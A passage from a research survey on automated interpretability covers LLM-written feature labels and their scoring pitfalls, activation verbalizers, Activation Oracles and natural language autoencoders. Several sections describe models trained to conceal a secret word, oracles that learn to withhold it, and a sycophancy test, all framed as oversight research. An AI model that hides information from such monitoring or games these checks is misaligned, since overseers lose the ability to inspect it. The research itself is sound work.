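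None of the injection experiments tests coining directly, because the injected concepts, such as bread and poetry, already have names. A success shows at most that a state can lead the model to an existing word for it. Lindsey came closest to testing nameless states by injecting random vectors and the negatives of concept vectors. Opus 4.1 detected random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength, but detected negatives about as well as ordinary concepts. The names it gave followed no pattern and included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". This wasn't a fair test of coining either, since the model wasn't invited to make up words and the vectors may not have stood for anything. A better test would inject a direction known to affect the model's behaviour but with no short English name, and ask the model to coin a term and define it. Fresh copies of the model could then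 try to use the definition to tell that direction from others.

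## Labels that one model writes for another model's features

A word for a model's internal state can come from another model. In automated interpretability, one language model reads text that activates a neuron or feature in another model and writes a short label for that neuron or feature. The model under study can also label its own features. An outside labeller isn't reporting on its own states, so the only issue is whether its label is accurate. Researchers usually check this by measuring how well the label predicts activations on new text.

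### From examples to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used version of the process in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the model under study on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 short passages with the active words marked and asked it to describe the pattern. The label for one feature, which was active in phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "circle back", began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

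The oldest way to score such labels is simulation, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A model uses the label to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

A feature might be active on "stop" only after a negation. Counting each word as one token, its activations might be 0, 8, 0 in "don't stop now" and 0, 0, 0 in "bus stop ahead". A model given only the label "the word 'stop'" would guess 0, 8, 0 for both, which gives a correlation of 0.63 with the actual activations. With the label "'stop' after a negation", it could reach a correlation of 1.

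Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed several tests that take less, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, a model uses the label to predict whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some words in the passage are marked, and the model classifies them as fitting the label or not. One common score for both tests averages the model's accuracy on active passages and its accuracy on inactive ones, so guessing scores 50%.

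The choice of inactive passages can decide which label wins. Suppose that six of ten active passages contain "don't stop" and four contain "won't stop". In one detection test, the ten inactive passages are random and never mention stopping. In another, they all use "stop" in other ways, as in "bus stop". These are the invented results for a broad label and a narrow one:

| Label | Active passages accepted | Random passages rejected | Score | Other "stop" passages rejected | Score |
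|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| The phrase "don't stop" | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% | 10 of 10 | 80% |

The broad label does best in the first test and no better than guessing in the second. Many studies choose inactive passages at random, which makes it easy for broad labels to score well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a harder set of inactive passages, in which a similar feature is active.

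### High scores for wrong labels

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, which was supposed to mean that they accounted for most of what strongly activated the neuron.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these high-scoring labels. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each label, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. They also collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the label. Only 64% of the text that fit the labels activated the neurons, and only 50% of the text that activated the neurons fit the labels. One neuron labelled "days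 of the week" activated on the word "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The high scores came from how Bills and colleagues chose the test passages. For each neuron, they used five passages containing its strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". The year 2001 will rarely appear in those ten passages, so the mistake usually doesn't lower the score.

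Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels could be used to find neurons that affect the model's answers. In their example, the prompt is "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The actual tasks involved numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Neurons chosen by their labels changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen neurons did, except on numbers. Neurons chosen because their activity closely followed the concept did much better, so useful neurons existed but selecting by label missed them.

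These results are for single neurons in an old model, labeled by another model that is also now old. But one cause of the errors also affects newer labels for sparse autoencoder features. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were specific but missed many weaker ones. Labels based on activations of all strengths covered more, but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

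### Labellers that run experiments

A labeller can do better if it can test its guesses. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built from several copies of GPT-5. It drafts four candidate labels from ten passages, writes new text that should activate the feature if a candidate is right, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for such features, had labelled one feature in Qwen3-4B "English negative contractions" with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't".

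Han and colleagues also measured how reliably a label can be used to write new text that activates the feature. Across four layers in each of three models, SAGE's labels scored between 0.23 and 0.97 on this test, and Neuronpedia's scored between 0.09 and 0.75. The difference was smaller for predicting activations on existing text, where SAGE's labels scored 0.65 to 0.83 and Neuronpedia's 0.52 to 0.70. A label can therefore be adequate for predicting activations on existing text but a poor guide to writing new text that activates the feature. Each of these figures is based on only ten features.

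Some features are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words associated with reputation, although no simple description covered the text that activated it. They scored descriptions of such effects by steering the model with the feature and measuring how much easier this made it to guess the description from the model's output. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high scores.

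Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, have their agent, DAFI, write one label for what activates a feature and another for what the feature makes the model write. In their example, a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" but promotes words like "cute" and "lovely", so neither "cat" nor "cute" fully describes it. Among features with reliable labels of both kinds, the two labels had different meanings in 70.7% of cases, which is a serious problem for giving each feature a single name.

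DAFI's labels for what activates a feature scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE's. DAFI's labels for a feature's effects scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method. DAFI revises its labels using the same kinds of score, so these figures probably overstate how good its labels are. DAFI also describes how a feature's trigger and effect are connected, and a language model rates this description. Two interpretability researchers independently rated 40 of these descriptions, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the model's.

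Scores also depend on what is being labelled. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), labels by GPT-4o-mini scored 87% for neurons in a network designed to have few neurons active at once, but only 57% for neurons in an ordinary small network. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used did much better on the neurons of a different model, so ordinary neurons can be labelled.

### How much a single score is worth

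When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels, the ratings agreed best with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). But fuzzing is the least reliable of the three when someone rewords a label. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. When they paraphrased the labels for features in two models, this share was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection but 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing.

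Choosing a new random set of passages lowered detection more, to 0.18 and 0.07. Average scores for whole sets of features changed much less. Researchers need the averages to compare labelling methods, but someone who wants a name for one feature needs that feature's own score to be reliable.

A scorer can do well without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2. The software that built the tests marked more words in inactive passages (3.6 on average) than in active ones (1.9). A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, scored 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels.

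Chen found no sign that the language models used this clue, and did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Labels still carried information when Chen removed such clues. On ordinary stretches of text, one commercial model's guesses correlated with the true activations at 0.33 on average when it had the real label, and at 0.01 when it had another feature's label.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

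In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good label scores require a trained model. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies in which random numbers replaced the learned parameters. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both versions, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

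In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The trained version did better in the smallest model, and Anthropic had also found a clear difference in an earlier test on a one-layer model.

A random network can get high scores because it still responds consistently to its input. If the word "file" always enters with the same embedding, it will tend to produce similar activations, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. "The word 'file'" is then an accurate label that is easy to score. Heap and colleagues' other control fits this explanation: when they gave a trained model a new random embedding every time a word appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

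They also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not increase, so many of their features probably stood for one or a few tokens.

The experiment shows that a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The labels may still be correct, since a feature in a random network can really be active only on "file". The experiment also doesn't show that features from trained models are just as trivial, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim this. A word can therefore match a measurable internal state and still describe only the input text.

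Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper, mostly blamed the scoring method. One pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to label, and that all three examples they had seen from the random networks were single-token features. Another quoted Anthropic's earlier test, in which the random model had features for words such as "span" and "nature" but its other features made little sense. The commenters defend sparse autoencoders well but not the scores, because they accept that an average score can't distinguish a dictionary of abstract concepts from a list of words.

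In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. When they forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), the labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. This control is weaker than it sounds, because a similarity of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change (1 − 0.8²), and the part of the autoencoder that decides when each feature is active could still learn freely. When they fixed that part at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

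### One concept, several features

The features available to label depend partly on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary often splits a feature into several narrower ones. In the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet, one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest became two in the next size up and eleven in the largest. Paulo and colleagues saw a related pattern in Gemma 2 9B, where about 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were active fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with 10% in a dictionary of 16,000.

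When a dictionary is too small, the opposite can happen, and concepts that often occur together may merge into one feature. A third problem, called absorption, is harder to notice. Because training favours few active features, an autoencoder with a narrow feature for praising someone's wisdom may not activate its general flattery feature on "Your wisdom is unquestionable". The label "flattery" would fit everything that activates the general feature but would wrongly predict that the feature activates on that sentence. A detection test that picks inactive passages at random would almost never catch the error, because few of them would contain flattery.

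*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists splitting, absorption and instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Instability means that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different features.

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features to test how well autoencoders recover them. In the more realistic of two versions, three of four common types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth type recovered 43%. Real models may differ from this simulation, but it shows that an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well even when most of its units don't match the true features.

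Researchers can't use label scores to choose a dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported similar scores across sizes, while Paulo and colleagues found higher scores for larger dictionaries. A higher score may only mean that narrower features are easier to describe.

A word sometimes fits a group of features better than a single feature. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used features to form hypotheses about how the behaviour of AI agents changed during training. Nine of the 20 hypotheses based on single features held up, compared with 26 of the 29 based on groups of related features. One group, for example, captured a habit of speaking like Napoleon.

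### What existing phrases leave out

OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that some neurons may represent concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. A labeller that has to describe such a neuron briefly in English is likely to name the nearest familiar concept in vague terms. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". They ask whether a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both.

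They suggest using a more formal language, such as a programming language, instead of new words. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) similarly writes labels in a structured language. This can make a label's limits clearer, but a concept without a name still has to be described using concepts that have one.

Another approach is to write longer labels, as SAGE does. Its description of one feature begins "Terrestrial lexeme/morpheme detector" and then lists the word fragments that activate it and how strongly. The usual scores don't penalise length, as Paulo and colleagues note, so a labeller doesn't score higher for finding a shorter expression.

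A coined word for a single feature would not improve these scores, because a model would need the word's definition to make predictions and could use the definition alone. But if forty features all involved the same unnamed distinction, one defined term could replace forty long descriptions and make it obvious that the features were related. The standard pipeline doesn't allow terms to be reused this way, because it writes and tests each label separately.

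To look for features that need a new word, researchers could compare scores that depend on a label with scores that don't. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* describes methods for judging whether a feature is interpretable without writing a label for it. A feature that scored well on those methods but badly with every English label would be a good candidate for a new word.

DAFI saves notes on which revisions worked and uses them when it labels new features. The notes raised the share of new features that passed all of DAFI's tests from 58% to 92%. They are advice on how to investigate a feature, but a labeller could keep a glossary of its own terms in much the same way.

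## Models trained to describe their own activations

The labelling methods above give a model passages of text in which a feature is active, but not the activations themselves. Other methods turn an activation into words directly, usually by putting it into a model's input in place of a word and asking the model what it means. Self-verbalization also has a model describe a vector in its input, but that vector is a new word's embedding, which is learned in training rather than computed from a particular text.

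### Reading out tokens and phrases

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, is the simplest way to read an activation, and it doesn't involve a question. It takes the step that turns a model's final vector into token probabilities and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens. A concept that takes several tokens to write can appear in the list only in pieces.

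*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", a model presumably has to work out that the object is a black hole. In Llama 3.1 8B, a refined version of the logit lens ranked "black" eighth among all tokens, but "black" could also begin "black coffee". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" still leaves the phrase ambiguous, because "hole black" has the same sum.

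The Concept Lens method takes high-ranking tokens as possible first tokens of a phrase and has the model complete each one with the original text in view, so that "black" may become "black hole". To get a vector for each candidate phrase, it puts the phrase into a fixed prompt that instructs the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. It collects the activations from the sentence about Paris, subtracts their usual values, and uses the difference as the phrase's vector. It then ranks phrases and single tokens together by how closely the directions of their vectors match that of the original activation.

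To check the vectors, Gong and colleagues split words into pieces, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". Among 500 whole words, the correct one was closest to the vector made from the pieces at least 98% of the time in all five models they tested. Averaging the vectors of the pieces identified the correct word at most 67% of the time.

The full method is less reliable. On 2,400 prompts that each depend on an unstated concept, it put the concept in the top ten at one or more layers 37% or 55% of the time, depending on which lens supplied the first tokens. A method with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts did so 22% of the time. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the full method put it in the top ten 80% to 99% of the time, so the main weakness is proposing candidates. The vectors also affect behaviour. Replacing one concept's vector with another's put the answer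 that fits the new concept in the model's top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for adding a random direction.

The model proposes candidates in existing language, so a concept without an established phrase would probably not be among them, and the method would return the nearest candidate instead. If every candidate scored badly, a word might be missing, or the search might have failed.

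### An activation in place of a word

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, let a model describe an activation in open-ended text. A researcher runs the model on some text and saves the activation at one token, usually the last. The researcher then writes a second prompt containing a placeholder and a question about it, such as "What is the name of the city?" While the model processes this prompt, the researcher overwrites the placeholder's activation with the saved one. The remaining layers process the saved activation as if the model had computed it there, and the model writes an answer. A model that reads activations this way is called a verbalizer, and the model that produced them is the target. If the same model is both verbalizer and target, no training is necessary.

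The same method works for the features of a sparse autoencoder, because a feature is also a vector. But the researcher has to choose the vector's length, since a direction has no natural one, and the model's description depends heavily on that choice. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted each feature of Llama 3.1 8B at five strengths, from 1 to 50 times its original length, and kept the best description. A judge model rated these descriptions 40 out of 100 for agreement with existing labels. Copying the label of the most similar feature in a labelled collection scored 59.

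Untrained verbalizers may also fail to use the information in an activation. Gong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that familiar word associations can override that information. The obvious remedy is to train the verbalizer.

### Training a verbalizer to answer questions

LatentQA, also from 2024, trains a model on questions and answers about activations. For example, the target model might be told to talk like a pirate, and the verbalizer has to describe the assistant's tone from the activations alone. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this to a much wider range of tasks in *Activation Oracles*, hoping to produce a general question-answerer.

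The prompt for an Activation Oracle gives the number of the layer, then one question mark as a placeholder for each activation, then the question. After the verbalizer's second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add each activation v to the verbalizer's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. Dividing v by its own length and multiplying by the length of h gives it the same length as h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, and a v of (0, 20) becomes (0, 5), which gives h′ = (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) would give the same result. This means no one has to choose a strength for each vector, but it discards the vector's original length.

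The training set had about a million examples. In roughly 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the text that produced the activations. The rest were LatentQA questions and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. The researchers trained oracles for three open models and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle started as a copy of the model whose activations it would read.

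They then tested the oracles on models that conceal information, including copies of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these copies, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer even when they have little evidence because they aren't trained to express doubt.

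### Does a model explain itself best?

Each Activation Oracle starts as a copy of its target. Li, Guo and colleagues tested whether a copy has an advantage. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them.

The verbalizers were trained on features of Llama 3.1 8B, with labels from Neuronpedia as the correct answers, and tested on 1,550 features left out of training. They were also tested on whole activations, which have no existing labels, so simulation scores were used instead.

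| Verbalizer | Agreement with labels, new features | Simulation score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned first | 74 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five | 40 | 0.43 |
| Copying the nearest feature's label | 59 | 0.39 |

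The target model beat Qwen and the much larger Llama 70B, as the hypothesis predicts. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final agreement with the labels, while Qwen reached 35%.

But two close relatives of the target did about as well as it did on new features, so the advantage isn't exclusive to the model itself. Singh and colleagues argue that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own representational space, while another model first has to learn how the target's vectors correspond to its own. The results in the table support this argument. Llama 70B improved a great deal when Li, Guo and colleagues first trained the layer that translates between the two models' vectors. On whole activations, even the untrained target scored twice as high as the trained Qwen, though it had five attempts. Li, Guo and colleagues also suggest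 that the similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one can explain the other. The two groups' disagreement is mostly about whether to call this privileged access.

The reply is less complete for their other two tasks, which used Qwen3 8B as the target. One task was to predict the result of activation patching. For example, would replacing some of the activations from "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of" change the answer to Italy? After training, Qwen predicted the result exactly 64% of the time and Llama 54%. The other task was to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change Qwen's answer, and to what. Qwen was right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. That task involves no inserted vector, so a mismatch between representational spaces can't directly explain Qwen's advantage. Qwen might have computed its answer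 with and without the hint, which is how Singh and colleagues explain a similar result by Binder and colleagues. Qwen got only 9% right without training, so training must have brought out any such ability.

Other evidence is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about each model's behaviour, and each judged the other's behaviour as well as the other judged its own. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's written explanation of its answer helped observers predict its behaviour more than an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

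A verbalizer closely related to the target model is the practical choice for putting the target's states into words, because it makes the activations easier to read. But such a verbalizer has also learned most of what the target has learned, which makes a correct answer harder to interpret.

### Two ways to know where Alice comes from

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) explain the problem with an example. A target model reads a text that mentions Alice, and a verbalizer receives the target's activations and has to name the country Alice comes from. If the target has learned the country, its activations may contain that information, and the verbalizer can decode it. Alternatively, the verbalizer may find only the name "Alice" in the activations and supply the country from its own training. If both models have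 learned the same facts, the answer will be the same either way, but it reveals something about the target beyond its input only if the country came from the activations.

To see which tests can distinguish these cases, the researchers added a text-only baseline, an ordinary copy of the verbalizer that received the original text and the question but no activations. They ran it on a test that earlier work had used to show that verbalizers succeed, with questions such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. On Llama 3.1 8B, the verbalizer trained on LatentQA and the text-only baseline both averaged 0.64 over six kinds of question, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline averaged 0.68 and the verbalizer 0.61.

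This shows that the test doesn't require access to the target's activations, but not how the trained verbalizer got its answers. The verbalizer and the baseline also scored somewhat differently on individual questions. On Llama, the verbalizer did better on athletes' sports (0.84 to 0.76) and the baseline on where foods come from (0.58 to 0.45).

The second explanation requires the verbalizer to be able to recover the input text from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this by training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to recover the text, which they call inversion. They rebuilt each input from the activations at layer 15 and had an ordinary Llama answer from the rebuilt text. Its scores averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the trained verbalizer reading the same layer. Inversion from a single activation was less accurate, and the answers were worse on some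 tasks. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses this two-step procedure as its method, turning an activation back into text and having a separate model answer questions from that text alone, so it is at least clear where the answers come from.

To give the target information that the verbalizer lacked, the researchers then invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained only the target on their biographies. The verbalizer had to answer from activations produced by text about these people.

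In one version, the attributes fitted what a reader might guess from the names, and the verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers then matched the original attributes, which the target model had never learned, better than the shuffled attributes that the target had learned. With made-up names and made-up attributes, the verbalizer got nothing right.

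Finally, they reversed the setup, training the verbalizer on the made-up world and having it read a target that knew nothing about it. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but this one averaged 0.27 over the six attributes, compared with 0.24 when the target did know the made-up world. Some of these answers would be right by luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Still, it made no visible difference whether the target had the knowledge that the verbalizer was supposedly reading.

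The failures may also occur because the activations don't contain the facts in a readable form. In the made-up world, a simple probe trained on the target's activations scored only about 0.25 on average. Karvonen and colleagues raise the same point about their own version of the test with shuffled attributes. Their targets answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions, which suggests the targets had learned the facts in a brittle way.

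Even so, the Activation Oracles did better than the earlier verbalizers. Oracles for open models identified about 14% of the shuffled attributes, compared with about 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 identified 35%. The input contained only the person's name, and the oracles had not been trained on the biographies. Verbalizers can therefore sometimes recover information stored only in the target model, though they miss most of it.

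### Same text, different state

Most of an Activation Oracle's training consists of predicting nearby text, which rewards inversion. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes tests in which inversion wouldn't help. The researchers gave Qwen3 32B problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They chose 54 phrases that could appear in its reasoning about either kind of problem, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle activations from both. The oracle gave the same verdict for both in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. This counts against the oracle only if Qwen's activations encoded that something was missing, which isn't certain.

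In another test, researchers edited Qwen's reasoning to change why it would reconsider its answer. In one case, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit made it use the last digit instead of an algebraic identity. The oracle read only the tokens ". Wait,", which were the same in both versions, and correctly reported the change. But the words "units digit" came just before those tokens. Whenever the oracle correctly reported a change, it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it read.

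Inversion can't easily explain some of the other results. When the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, its text hardly changed. A model that read the text didn't detect the shift, but the oracle did. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides stronger evidence, though its verbalizers were trained to make the activation recoverable from their words. Three copies of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, processed identical text, and the verbalizer gave a different answer for each copy.

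Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made such comparisons part of a benchmark and trained oracles that did better on it. They asked about what the target was about to write, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the text so far. This and other changes raised the benchmark score from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The new oracles were also more sensitive to differences in earlier context when the tokens were the same. But when trained on particular tasks, they matched simple probes and never clearly beat them.

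A verbalizer can also have information that its answers don't show. Older oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "no" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than chance. But when Bauer and colleagues ranked the examples by comparing the scores it gave to "yes" and "no", a sycophantic example ranked above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time.

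Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training can create a gap between the information inside an oracle and its answers, even for a single word. They trained copies of Qwen3 8B to hide a word such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained oracles on the activations of those copies. For models trained to give hints about their word, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret word only 35%. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, which had learned not to output it. The absence of a word from a verbalizer's answer is therefore weak evidence that the target lacks the concept.

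### What a coined word has to beat

Even if a verbalizer coined a term for a recurring activation pattern, defined it and used it consistently, the term might describe only the text that produced the activations, which the verbalizer could have recovered from them. A word that a model coins while examining itself has the same problem. Testing the term therefore requires comparing two readers who both know its definition, one with the activations and the other with only the text. If the term names something that the text doesn't reveal, the reader with the activations should be better at saying where it applies.

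The result depends on how much text the text-only reader gets. Jakkli and colleagues had a model explain from text why Qwen was about to reconsider its answer. The model got none of 181 cases right when given only the few tokens whose activations the oracle had read, and 51 right when also given the user's question. An activation carries information from everything before it, so a fair baseline should include all of that text. The text-only reader should also have the same training as the verbalizer, since part of the verbalizer's advantage may come from practice at giving short, direct answers.

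A tie between the oracle and a text-only reader would be harder to interpret if the reader is a copy of the target, because it can recompute much the same activations as it reads. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained such a baseline the same way as the oracle, but on text instead of activations, and it performed similarly. They don't consider the result strong evidence. They add that if it held for every task, an oracle would be no more useful than reading the text for monitoring a model, but it could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information.

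The clearest way to test a coined term, as with a model's self-reports, is therefore to change the model's internal state without changing the text. A researcher could do this by steering the target model or by using differently trained copies of it. Existing verbalizers are unlikely to produce a term to test. Li, Guo and colleagues rewarded theirs for matching Neuronpedia's labels, and the Activation Oracles learned from answers and passages in ordinary language, so neither training method encouraged new words.

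## Explanations that must rebuild the activation

The trained verbalizers described so far learned from examples with known answers, so somebody had already put most of what they learned to report into words. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers. One copy of a model describes an activation, and another copy has to rebuild the activation from that description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026 and applied it to three of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed a very similar design for the open model Qwen3-8B.

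### The round trip

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it to a more restricted form. In a sparse autoencoder, that form is a short list of active features. In the autoencoders discussed here, it is text, which is less than 500 tokens long in Anthropic's version.

The target model stays frozen. It processes some text, and the researchers save its activation at one token, from a layer about two-thirds of the way up. The verbalizer is a copy of the target. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector, replacing one token's embedding in the prompt with the saved activation, and it writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It receives only the snippets, and a learned matrix and constant convert its activation at the last token into an estimate of the saved activation.

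Training tries to reduce the squared distance between the original activation h, scaled to length 1, and the estimate ĥ. To make this error easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. Suppose two texts produce the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation's squared distance from it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first text and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, its squared errors are 0.08 and 0.20, which average 0.14. The FVE is 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72. A reconstructor that returned (0.5, 0.5) for every description would score 0, and one that returned each text's activation for the other would score −3.

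### Where the words come from

At first, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it started as a copy of the target, which had never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text that broke off at random points and asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" about at that point. One snippet about Korean history ended with "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude noted in its summary that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

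The explanations' initial vocabulary therefore comes from Claude's guesses about a text, not from the target's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries persisted through the rest of training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that a verbalizer that starts from deliberately false summaries still makes almost entirely false claims at the end of training.

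The main phase uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to smaller errors. Meanwhile, training also adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors on the descriptions it receives.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer's language close to what it was after the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this keeps the text fluent. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a set of probabilities has moved. A word that now has probability p, and had probability p₀ after the warm start, contributes p · log(p/p₀) to the divergence. Suppose the verbalizer now writes a word half the time. If the word's probability was 0.1 after the warm start, it contributes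 0.5 · log 5 ≈ 0.8. If the word is a coinage like "echoflux" that started at one in a million, it contributes about 6.6. The verbalizer can still adopt a new word, but only if the word improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the added penalty.

### Do the explanations become more informative?

After training, the Claude versions reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

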